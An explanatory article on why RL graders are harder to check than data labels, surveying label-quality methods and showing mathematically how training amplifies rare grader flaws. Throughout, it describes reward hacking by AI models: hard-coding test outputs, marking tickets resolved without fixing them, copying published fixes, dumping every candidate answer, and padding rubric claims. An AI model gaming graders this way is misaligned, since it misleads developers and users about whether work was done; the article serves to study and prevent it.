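# Why checking a written grader is harder than checking a label

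## What is a grader, and how does it differ from a label?

A label is a recorded judgement about one fixed item, such as the correct answer to one exam question. A grader scores whatever an AI model produces when it attempts a task, and is either a program or a written rubric that a language model applies. Research papers also call it a verifier, a checker or a reward function. Developers train models on both labels and graders. Graders are harder to check mostly because the person writing one has to decide how to score attempts that nobody has made yet, while the person writing a label has the item in front of them.

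Graders became central to language models through reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving scores instead of copying worked examples. In an early 2026 account of the trade in training tasks, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain trace the current wave to o1, a model that OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek then popularised the method with its R1 model, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors.

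### A label and a grader for the same subject

The statement "the median of 3, 1, 2 is 2" is a label. Anyone can check it by sorting the numbers and looking at the middle one, and once someone has checked it, it stays right.

Now take a task: write a function that returns the median of any list of numbers. For a list of odd length, the median is the middle number after sorting. For a list of even length, it is the average of the two middle numbers. Suppose the grader runs each submitted function on three lists and passes it if all three results match:

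```
median([3, 1, 2]) == 2
median([8, 4, 6]) == 6
median([9, 4, 1, 7, 8]) == 7
```

All three expected values are correct, and the first line is the label from above written as code. But all three lists have odd length, so a function that sorts the list and returns one middle element passes every test. Given 1, 2, 3, 10, it returns 3 instead of 2.5, and it makes the same mistake on every even-length list whose two middle numbers differ. Someone who checked each expected value separately would find three correct labels and miss this problem.

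Adding tests helps only if they cover the missing case. Invent with Python, a collection of programming exercises, includes the same task with a better grader. The faulty function fails one of its tests, which uses a list of ten numbers and has an expected result of 5.5. The grader also shuffles a list of nine numbers a thousand times and tests the function after each shuffle, but the faulty function would pass all of those tests.

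Real graders have had gaps of this kind. The HumanEval benchmark has 164 hand-written programming problems, with an average of 7.7 tests each, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced it. Other researchers later built an extended version with 80 times as many tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) includes examples of programs that pass the original tests but fail the extended ones. The code model CodeGen-6B wrote one of them for the simple task of returning the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B is old and weak by now, but a stronger model would have been graded with the same incomplete tests.

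### One round of training

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It is viewed as a probability distribution over attempts because, given a task, it produces some attempts often and others rarely. One complete attempt is a rollout, and the score the grader gives a rollout is the reward.

In each round, the training software draws a task and has the policy attempt it several times. The attempts differ because the policy picks its words partly at random. The grader scores each attempt, often with just 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The software then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that higher-scoring attempts become more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely.

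Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the figures for one large run in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. At each step they sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and they ran 10,400 steps. That multiplies out to about 5.3 million graded attempts. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization, compares every attempt with the others at the same question:

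advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Two other terms in the update formula limit this change. One caps how much a single update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and the other penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

Suppose that of 16 attempts at the median task, four handle every list correctly, eight sort the list and return one middle element, and four forget to sort. The three-list grader rewards the first twelve. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each rewarded program gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each unsorted one about −1.73. The eight programs that return one middle element get the same credit as the four correct ones. After enough rounds, the unsorted programs become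 rare and whole groups score 1. Every advantage in such a group is zero because, as Barber and Denain explain, identical scores carry no information about which approach works better. The model then learns nothing more from this task, though it still produces the wrong program, quite possibly in most attempts. *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, describes training as moving the model toward "solutions that pass the verifiers", which are the same as correct solutions only if the verifiers are right.

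### Grader errors and reward hacking

A grader can accept wrong work, which is a false positive, or reject correct work, which is a false negative. Gupta and Joshi define the false positive rate as the probability that the grader gives a reward of 1 when its designer intended 0, and the false negative rate as the probability that it gives 0 when the designer intended 1. Of the 16 median programs, twelve are wrong and the grader accepts eight of those, so its false positive rate is two thirds. If the error in all twelve had been a missing sort, the same grader's rate would have been zero. The rate therefore depends on both the grader and the attempts it grades, which the policy produces.

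The designer's intent is not always obvious either. Gupta and Joshi point out that if a mathematics task is meant to reward valid reasoning, a correct answer reached through flawed steps is also a false positive. A grader that checks only final answers cannot detect this error.

False negatives, where a grader marks correct answers wrong, can lower a score substantially. Anthropic's January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that the company's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, whose grader marked "96.12" wrong because the stored answer was "96.124991…". The model scored 95% after researchers fixed this and other faults and ran it with less restrictive supporting software. The guide does not report how much of the 53-point gain came from fixing the grader.

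Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing the intended task. Prime Intellect, a company that builds training tasks, describes it as exploiting gaps between the reward signal and the behaviour the reward was supposed to produce. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, gives the standard coding example, in which a model rewarded only for passing tests learns to write the expected outputs directly into its program. For the median task, such a function would return 2, 6 and 7 for the three test lists without computing anything. The definition doesn't depend on intent. The function that returns one middle element might look like an honest mistake and the hard-coded one like cheating, but both earn a reward of 1, and training reinforces both.

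Auriel W also observes that reinforcement learning has no fixed dataset, because the model generates its own training data as it acts and every reward becomes a data point. A wrong label spoils one item, but a gap in a grader produces a new wrong judgement each time the model gives an output the grader misjudges, and the rewards make the model give such outputs more often.

### The main kinds of grader

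The simplest grader is an answer key with a program that compares answers. For the mathematics problems in DeepSeek's run, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, for example inside a box, so that a rule-based program could find it and compare it with the stored one. A program that matches characters will treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different, even though they are equal. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

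Some graders contain labels, because an answer key is a set of labels, one per question. These labels can be wrong like any others. The same survey reports that in one sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors. A buyer can inspect the answer key with ordinary label checks, but those checks don't cover the comparison program.

For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. The median grader is an example. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from public software projects, uses the projects' own test suites, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Here too, each expected value is a label. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) shows a task from another benchmark, MBPP, that asks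 for a function to check whether all the dictionaries in a list are empty. One test expects True for a list that begins with the non-empty entry {1,2}. The paper marks that test as wrong and says the tests for this task are also too weak, since a wrong solution passes them. The task therefore has both a bad label and a gap in coverage, and correcting the label would not close the gap.

When a model acts inside simulated software, a grader can check the final state of the system. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may say the flight is booked, but the grader checks the database for a reservation. This guards against empty claims of success, but it doesn't help if the designer chose the wrong state to check. Auriel W describes a customer-support task that gives reward when a ticket's status changes from open to resolved. The model learns to click "resolve" while the customer still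 has the problem.

Open-ended work, such as a research report or a conversation with an angry customer, has no single final state or stored answer to match. Developers instead write a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether the agent explained the resolution clearly, and have a language model apply it. Anthropic's guide describes these graders as flexible, but notes that they can give the same work different scores on different runs and need to be calibrated against human graders.

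A reward model is similar to a rubric, but it is a model trained on labels to predict a score. Guo and colleagues trained one on 66,000 pairs of responses in which an earlier DeepSeek model had preferred one response to the other, and a second on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe. They used neither for mathematics or coding, because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training. Even for general tasks, they used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps could lead to hacking. Checking all 66,000 pairs would show whether the training data was sound, but not what score the finished model would give to a response unlike any of them.

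### From selling labels to selling graders

The difference now matters commercially because firms that used to sell labels sell tasks with graders attached. Barber and Denain name Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing as companies that once mainly supplied human-labelled data and now also sell training environments, meaning simulated software and the tasks to perform in it. Mercor bought the environment builder Deeptune in July 2026. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's network of more than 5 million experts writes both the tasks and the graders. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the boom in AI data companies, reports that demand in China has also moved from labelling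 to tasks, environments and graders. It also says that model developers there have begun to test whether purchased data improves their models, and that they blacklist suppliers whose data is bad.

Barber and Denain base their account of what buyers want on 18 people at environment start-ups, newer AI labs and frontier labs. They spoke to nine and got written answers from the other nine. The interviewees are anonymous and some sell the product, so their figures are best read as trade estimates. Several, including a founder on the selling side and a researcher at a newer lab, put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000. The founder said $20,000 was possible but rare. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that training spends about $2,400 of computing on each task, which is twelve times the price of a $200 task and is largely wasted if the grader is bad.

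Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking more consistently than any other quality. One called it soundness: "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." A researcher at a newer lab said the model may, for example, look up a published solution or, in a carelessly prepared code repository, open later versions of the project that already contain the fix. In both cases the final tests pass and every expected value in them is correct.

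A buyer of labels has routine ways to check a delivery, such as mixing in gold questions, whose answers the buyer already knows, or paying several people to label the same item. The interviewees described a process closer to debugging for graders. Barber and Denain report that a grader is rarely robust on the first pass, and one founder described "many many iterations to check against reward hacking".

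## How are labels checked, and why do those checks work?

Most ways of checking labels come either from medicine, where doctors who examine the same patient can disagree, or from crowdsourcing, where a buyer splits a job into small tasks and pays many people online to do them. These checks work largely because a label doesn't change, so a model that trains on it next month will get the same label the buyer checked today.

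As an example, take a company that has paid people to label 100,000 photos yes or no, according to whether they show a bicycle.

### Gold questions

The company can mix in some photos whose correct labels it already knows. If the labellers can't tell which ones they are, their accuracy on these photos is a fair estimate of their accuracy on the rest. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field, describes this as a common method and cites researchers who consider it among the most objective measures of a worker's performance.

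Ten gold questions with a pass mark of nine are enough to stop almost everyone who guesses. A guesser has about a 1% chance of passing (11 in 1,024), while someone who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance. But ten questions are too few for finer distinctions, since someone who is right only 80% of the time still has a 38% chance of passing.

The mix of answers in the gold questions also matters. If only 5% of the photos show a bicycle and the gold questions have the same mix, a worker who always answers "no" will be right 95% of the time and pass as often as a careful one. Daniel and colleagues cite a finding by El Maarry and colleagues that a very uneven mix of answers is the biggest threat to this method. The company can avoid the problem by choosing five gold photos with a bicycle and five without, so that a worker who always answers "no" gets only five of the ten right and fails.

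Good gold questions are expensive because someone reliable has to answer them first. The survey mentions that buyers can save money by generating new gold questions from answers they have already collected and found correct.

### Random spot checks

Gold questions test the labelers. To test the labels they deliver, the company can have an expert check a random sample.

Suppose the expert checks n labels and finds no errors. If a share p of all the labels is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

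(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a company checks a sample of 300 labels and finds no errors, it can conclude by the rule of three that the batch's error rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A batch with 1% errors would produce an error-free sample of that size only about 5% of the time. A bound of 0.1% requires 3,000 error-free labels. The size of the batch hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 300 error-free labels give the same bound for a batch of 100,000 photos as for one of 10 million.

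Factories use the same arithmetic in acceptance sampling, where the buyer decides in advance how many items to inspect and how many errors to allow before rejecting the batch. If the buyer inspects 300 items and allows no errors, even a good batch with only 0.1% errors fails 26% of the time. If the buyer inspects 775 and allows up to three errors, a batch with 1% errors still fails about 95% of the time, but one with 0.1% errors passes 99% of the time.

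The sample has to be random, and an audit of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photos, shows why. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets. They used software to flag labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, then showed flagged items to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The average error rate was at least 3.3% across the ten sets, and the rate was 5.8% for the 50,000 ImageNet photos they used.

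Experts then reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photos that the software had not flagged, one from each category, and found fault with 16% of the labels. Since 89% of the photos were unflagged, this added about 14 percentage points to ImageNet's estimated error rate, bringing it to nearly 20%. The experts judged labels wrong 2.6 times as often in flagged photos as in unflagged ones, so the software helped find errors, but it took a random sample to show how many it had missed.

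### Several labels for one item

The company can also have several people label each photo and take the majority answer. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, give the formula for an odd number of labellers, 2N + 1, who each have the same probability p of being right and whose errors are independent:

probability that the majority is right = sum over i = 0 to N of C(2N+1, i) × p^(2N+1−i) × (1 − p)^i

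Here i is the number of labellers who are wrong, and C(2N+1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. With five labellers who are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right if nobody, one person or two people are wrong:

0.8^5 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 ≈ 0.94

So five people who each get one photo in five wrong will together get only about one in seventeen wrong. How much a vote helps depends on how good the labellers are to begin with:

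| One labeller is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Voting makes labels less accurate if the labellers do worse than a coin toss, and it can also do so if they differ a lot in skill. If three labellers are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their majority is right 80% of the time, so using only the best labeller would be more accurate.

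*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared labels from non-experts with labels from experts on five language tasks. The non-experts were recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and ten of them labelled each item, giving 21,690 labels for about $26. On rating the emotions in news headlines, it typically took the average of four non-experts to match the agreement that a single expert had with other experts. For fear, even ten non-experts fell short. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, a vote of ten non-experts matched the expert answer 89.7% of the time, while earlier studies had found that experts agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of such items.

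### Agreement between labellers

Often a buyer has only two labels per item and no known answers. The usual approach is then to measure how often the two labellers agree and correct for agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, does this as follows:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labelers would agree if each kept their own share of yes and no answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

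Two labellers who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% of the time. If half the photos show a bicycle, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% of the photos show one, each labeller says "yes" to 14% of all photos, chance agreement rises to about 76%, and kappa drops to 0.25, even though the labellers are as accurate as before.

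Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that a high kappa is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. The example above shows why it isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient because kappa also counts agreement on wrong answers, so two people who answered every yes-or-no question wrongly would score a perfect 1. Low agreement is still a useful warning that the instructions are unclear or the items are hard, but the buyer can't use it to decide which labeller to believe.

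*Measuring the reliability of clinical data*, an article on medical diagnosis, explains that the answers of three independent observers are enough to estimate how often each is wrong, but those of two are not. Counting the unknowns shows why. Each bicycle labeller has two error rates, one for missing bicycles and one for reporting bicycles that aren't there. The share of photos that show a bicycle is also unknown, so with two labellers there are five unknowns. Their answers can combine in four ways, but the four frequencies add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers. With three labellers there are seven unknowns, and the eight possible combinations supply seven independent numbers, which is just enough.

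### Estimating each labeller's errors

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a general method for estimating labellers' error rates on patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable. Their model includes the probability that each labeller gives each possible answer, given each possible true answer. It also includes how common each true answer is.

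The company needs the true answers to work out the labellers' error rates, and needs the error rates to work out the true answers. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a rough guess at one of these, such as using the majority votes as the true answers, and then alternates between two steps. According to Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* software, one step estimates the probability of each true answer from the current error rates, and the other re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities. The steps repeat until the estimates barely change.

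Passonneau and Carpenter work through an example of the first step, which fits the bicycle photos. Suppose 20% of photos show a bicycle, and three labellers answer "yes" at these rates:

| | Says "yes" when there is a bicycle | Says "yes" when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 75% | 40% |
| Labeller B | 65% | 30% |
| Labeller C | 90% | 20% |

For one photo, A and B say "yes" and C says "no". The model multiplies the probabilities for each case:

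bicycle: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

no bicycle: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the photo shows a bicycle is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%, although the majority said it does. This is partly because bicycles are rare in this example. But even if half the photos showed one, the probability would be only 34%, because C seldom misses a bicycle and the other two often report one that isn't there.

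The model also handles some bad labellers well. If someone says "yes" 90% of the time whatever the photo shows, their answers cancel out of the calculation. A labeller with a consistent bias can still be informative once the model has estimated the bias. But as Passonneau and Carpenter point out, if too many labellers deliberately give wrong answers, the model cannot distinguish the correct answers from the wrong ones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016) note in *Spectral Methods Meet EM* that the function the method maximises can have more than one peak, so it is hard to guarantee that the method finds the best solution.

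A buyer with gold questions, whose answers are already known, can measure each labeller's error rates directly. Snow and colleagues did this and used the error rates to weight the votes. The simplest version uses only a labeller's overall accuracy a and gives each vote the weight ln(a ÷ (1 − a)), so one labeller who is right 90% of the time outweighs five who are right 60% of the time. Snow and colleagues used a fuller version, with separate error rates for each true answer. It raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on the sentence task and 3.4 on a task about the order of events.

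Passonneau and Carpenter used the Dawid-Skene model to infer the meanings of 45 words in context from labels by up to 25 crowd workers per sentence. The labels cost less than half as much as those from trained annotators, and the model assigned high probabilities to most of its answers, including for words on which the trained annotators had often disagreed. Those probabilities are reliable only to the extent that the workers' errors were independent, as the model assumes.

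### Screening by approval rate

A buyer can also choose labellers by their track record. Mechanical Turk lets buyers admit only workers whose past submissions were accepted at or above a minimum rate, and Daniel and colleagues list this acceptance rate among the usual measures of a worker's reliability. The new buyer doesn't have to do any checking to get this rate, because earlier buyers have already done it.

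A worker's approval rate can be misleading because many buyers may check very little of the work. If a worker gets 20% of items wrong, and buyers inspect one item in ten and accept the rest, they will reject 2% of the work and the worker will have a 98% approval rate. The survey also cites Gaikwad and colleagues on "reputation inflation", in which people give good ratings to workers they wouldn't want to hire again.

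Looking at some of the worker's output may be a better use of time. According to the same survey, Hata and colleagues could predict workers' long-term quality from a buyer's ratings of their first five tasks.

### Four assumptions

These methods depend, in different combinations, on four assumptions:

- Someone can know the right answer for each sampled item.
- The sample comes from the items that the buyer will actually use.
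- Labellers make their errors independently of one another.
- One wrong label does only limited harm.

They are reasonable for many labelling jobs, which is why the checks are useful, but all four can fail for labels as well as for graders.

Even experts sometimes get a label wrong. In one task, Snow and colleagues asked people which sense of the word "president" a sentence used. The majority disagreed with the expert label on only one of 177 examples. In that example, the expert label said the Egyptian president was the head of a company, while nine of the ten workers chose the right sense. A buyer who had used that sentence as a gold question would have marked down those nine workers.

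Some items have no single right answer. When experts reviewed ImageNet photos for Northcutt and colleagues, with at least two experts per photo, they initially agreed on only 77%. In more than half of the faults they found among the unflagged photos, the original label and another label both fit. The estimate of nearly 20% errors therefore includes many photos whose original label was defensible.

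The sampling assumption is the easiest to satisfy for labels, because the company already has the 100,000 photos it will use and can draw its sample from them. A careless sample can still be unrepresentative. Passonneau and Carpenter describe a standard practice in language research in which several annotators label a small sample until they agree well enough, and then a single annotator labels each remaining item. They note that researchers have paid surprisingly little attention to whether the sample represents the rest. Gold questions have a similar weakness if workers learn to recognise them, because workers can then answer those carefully and rush the others.

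Independence fails more often, and the effect on a majority vote can be large. Suppose the instructions don't say whether a bicycle painted on a road sign counts, and every labeller gets those photos wrong. If those photos make up 10% of the total, and each labeller is right on 8 out of 9 of the others, each labeller is right 80% of the time overall. A majority of five is then right 89% of the time, compared with 94% if their errors were independent, and adding more labellers can't raise it above 90%.

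Passonneau and Carpenter describe a project to mark names in text where annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, so they agreed with each other while being wrong. ImageNet has a different source of shared confusion, because its list of categories includes two called "crane" and two called "maillot".

Labellers may also copy from each other or from the same source. Daniel and colleagues describe workers who collude, duplicate answers from elsewhere or have software generate them. Snow and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk guarantees only that labels come from different accounts, and one person could break the rules by running several. If five accounts all submit the answers of one person who is right 80% of the time, the vote is still right 80% of the time, but the perfect agreement makes the labels look excellent. The same would happen if five honest workers all asked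 the same chatbot. Hidden gold questions can still catch this, because they test the answers against the truth instead of against each other.

### How much harm a wrong label does

A wrong label in a test set affects the score on one item. In a set of 50,000 photos, one wrong label changes a model's measured accuracy by at most 0.002 percentage points. In training, the harm depends on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern.

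Sheng and colleagues tested the effect of random label errors on 12 data sets. They hid the true labels, and whenever their simulation bought a label, it received the true one with probability p and the opposite one otherwise. They then trained decision trees, simple models that sort items by a series of questions, and tested them on held-out items with correct labels. On a mushroom data set, the model learned nothing from labels that were right half the time, however many it was given. When labels were right more often than that, more examples improved the model, even though the share of wrong labels stayed the same.

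Random errors don't favour any particular kind of item. If 1,000 very similar mushrooms each have a 60% chance of a correct label, about 600 labels will be right and 400 wrong, and a model that follows the majority will learn the correct answer. So buying extra labels for the same items isn't always the best use of money. When the buyer already had 50 mushrooms and labels were 80% accurate, buying new examples with one label each improved the model more than relabelling the existing ones. With 100 mushrooms and 60% accuracy, relabelling was better.

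These experiments use old, simple models and artificial errors. Their results are close to a best case because, as Sheng and colleagues say, real labellers would probably make correlated errors and find some items harder than others.

Errors that follow a pattern differ because a model can learn the pattern. If labellers mark every white mushroom as edible, more examples only reinforce the mistake. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the errors in their test sets were mostly systematic. Correcting them barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But when they scored the models on the mislabelled photos alone, the large model NASNet ranked first against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. One explanation is that the larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes.

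Northcutt and colleagues don't settle what caused the reversal, but the way they chose the photos may explain part of it. They used another fairly small model, ResNet-50, to flag suspicious labels and suggest replacements, which could favour models that make similar predictions. ResNet-50 rose to second place. Still, the result is a reason to check what the errors in a batch have in common as well as counting them. If 1% of the bicycle labels are wrong at random, the company can probably ignore them, but if those errors are all on photos of children's bicycles, a model may learn that children's bicycles aren't bicycles.

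## Why can a grader pass a large spot check and still reward the wrong behaviour?

A spot check measures how often a grader is wrong on a sample of outputs. Training then shifts the policy towards outputs the grader accepts, including wrong ones. So the measured error rate can be accurate at the time of the check and much too low a few thousand training steps later.

Take a grader for maths questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. It passes any response that contains the correct number. Nearly all responses consist of a single number, and the grader judges those correctly. But a response that lists every number from 0 to 999 passes on every question. Suppose the policy produces such a list once in 10,000 attempts before training.

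If the list appears in about one of every 10,000 outputs, an expert who checks 300 at random has only about a 3% chance of seeing it. Otherwise the expert finds nothing and concludes, by the rule of three, that the error rate is below about 1%. That conclusion is correct, but in 100,000 rollouts the list will still appear about ten times, and the grader will give it full reward each time. In a run with 5.3 million graded attempts, like DeepSeek's, it would appear about 530 times even if training never made it more common.

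A bigger check helps only with flaws above a certain frequency. Checking 30,000 outputs would give a 95% chance of catching this flaw. But it would miss a one-in-a-million flaw 97% of the time, even though a run of 5.3 million attempts would trigger that flaw about five times.

Even a few appearances of the flaw can matter because of how the training software assigns credit. Under DeepSeek's formula, a list that is the only one of 16 attempts to pass gets an advantage of about +3.87, compared with +0.58 when 12 of the 16 pass. Training therefore reinforces wrongly passed lists most strongly on questions that the policy can't otherwise answer.

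### What training does to a rare flaw

For an idealised version of training, a formula gives the end result. Many training methods reward the policy for high scores but penalise it for moving away from the starting policy. They try to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, averaged over the outputs that the new policy produces. β sets how much reward the policy must gain to justify a move of a given size.

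Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the policy that maximises this:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof based on using the formula to rewrite the objective as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and this optimum. The first term is fixed, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy equals the optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward.

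With pass-or-fail reward and β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the probability of every accepted output by exp(20), or about 485 million, and leaves rejected outputs as they were, before Z scales everything down again. The number list and an honest correct answer get the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If the starting policy produces the list with probability p and an honest correct answer with probability s, then both before and after training:

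flaw's share of rewarded work = p ÷ (p + s)

With p = 1/10,000, the result depends on how often the policy can answer the question honestly:

| Honest success rate before training | Flaw's share of rewarded work |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 50% |
| One in a million | 99% |

In every row, nearly everything the trained policy produces passes the grader, so the second column also shows roughly how often the policy now lists numbers. On the easiest question, lists rise from 0.01% of attempts to 0.1%, which few people would notice. On the hardest, they rise from 0.01% to 99%, even though the grader, the flaw and the penalty are the same. Someone who spot-checked the starting policy's attempts at the hardest question would learn little about this, because nearly all 300 outputs would be wrong answers that the grader correctly rejects.

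*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes training at this optimum as a filter that increases the total probability of accepted outputs without changing their mix. This holds for each question separately, but the overall mix can still change a lot. Suppose the policy attempts the easiest and the hardest question in the table equally often. Before training, almost all the rewarded work comes from the easy question, and the flaw accounts for 0.2% of the total. After training, answers to both questions pass nearly every time, and the flaw accounts for about 50% of the total, although its share within each question hasn't changed.

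### Graded scores make it worse

If exploiting the flaw earns more than honest work, training also changes the mix of answers to each question. Suppose a language model grades research reports against a rubric. An honest report meets half the criteria and scores 0.5, while a report that only claims to meet every criterion scores 1. At the start of training, 1% of the policy's reports are honest ones of that quality and 0.01% are empty claims, so the honest reports are 100 times as common.

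With β = 0.05, the formula multiplies the flaw's probability by exp(20) and the honest report's by exp(10). This raises the odds of the flaw over the honest report by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000, to about 220 to 1.

A stronger penalty reduces the effect but also makes honest reports less common. With β = 0.2, the policy ends up exploiting the flaw about once for every eight honest reports, but it writes honest reports only 11% of the time, and most of its output still scores zero.

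### Where real training differs

Actual training runs don't reach this optimum. They take a limited number of steps and can't reinforce a flaw that never turns up in the sampled attempts. Li and colleagues point out that developers often use a small penalty or none. The policy also uses the same weights for every question, so a reward for listing numbers on one question can make lists more likely on others, and a list that doesn't earn the reward can make them less likely.

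Because of this sharing, a flaw can end up with a larger or smaller share than the formula predicts. In experiments with a tiny model that multiplied single digits, Li and colleagues compared two repairs to a faulty grader. One removed a wrong answer that the grader accepted on every question, and the other removed the same number of errors scattered across questions. Both repairs left the same number of errors, but after training, the model was right 99% of the time with the first and 91% with the second. With larger training steps, the gap was 38 percentage points. The model had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had planted the errors, so these numbers may not carry over to large models. Still, the experiments show that a grader's error count can be a poor guide to how a model trained with it will behave.

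A rising average reward doesn't show that the model is improving either, because the share of correct attempts can fall at the same time. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of attempts and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of attempts are correct. Later it accepts 60%, but three tenths of those are wrong. Average reward has risen by 10 percentage points, while the share of correct attempts has fallen to 42%. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when this happens for a grader that never changes and never rejects correct work, assuming training takes very small, noise-free steps.

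They also prove that the problem can't be detected from the record of such a run alone. The record contains the questions, the attempts, the grader's scores and anything that can be computed from them. It would be identical if every accepted attempt were correct, because training depends only on the grader's scores. Telling the two cases apart requires some outside knowledge of which attempts are correct.

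### Is the program at fault, or the optimisation?

A grader differs from a set of labels in two ways. It is a program instead of a list of separate judgements, and it grades outputs that training has selected for their scores instead of a fixed set of items. The bicycle photos can help separate these two differences.

Suppose the company replaces its labellers with a rule that labels a photo "yes" if its caption contains the word "bike". This kind of rule is called a labelling function. Snorkel, a system that Ratner and colleagues introduced in 2017, combines the outputs of many such functions to label large data sets. The rule makes mistakes, for example on photos of dirt bikes. But the company can run it on its 100,000 photos and get a sound estimate of the error rate by checking a random sample of the results, because the photos and captions don't change in response to the rule.

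Now suppose the company starts buying new photos and pays for each one that the rule marks "yes". Sellers will soon write "bike" in every caption. The rule hasn't changed, and the old spot check was done properly, but the error rate it found doesn't apply to the new photos.

| | Fixed items | Items that earn a reward if accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A person judges each item | Labellers mark 100,000 existing photos | Sellers submit photos and earn money when a labeller says "yes" |
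| A program judges every item | A caption rule marks the same 100,000 photos | Sellers earn money when the caption rule says "yes"; a policy trains on a grader |

A spot check works for both a written grader and a human labeller when the items are fixed. When acceptance earns a reward, optimising for that reward can make the check out of date for either one. For example, sellers could learn which tricycles a hurried labeller mistakes for bicycles and submit more of them.

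A program leaves more room for that damage. A labeller who sees the hundredth photo of a blank wall captioned "bike" will probably notice something odd, while the rule will accept it every time. A program also has to handle far more inputs than anyone can check. The multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues had only 64 questions with 100 possible two-digit answers each, so a table of 6,400 entries covered everything the grader could do, and a person could check each entry like a label. But if answers can be 20 tokens long (tokens are the word pieces language models write in) and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each question has about 10^94 possible answers.

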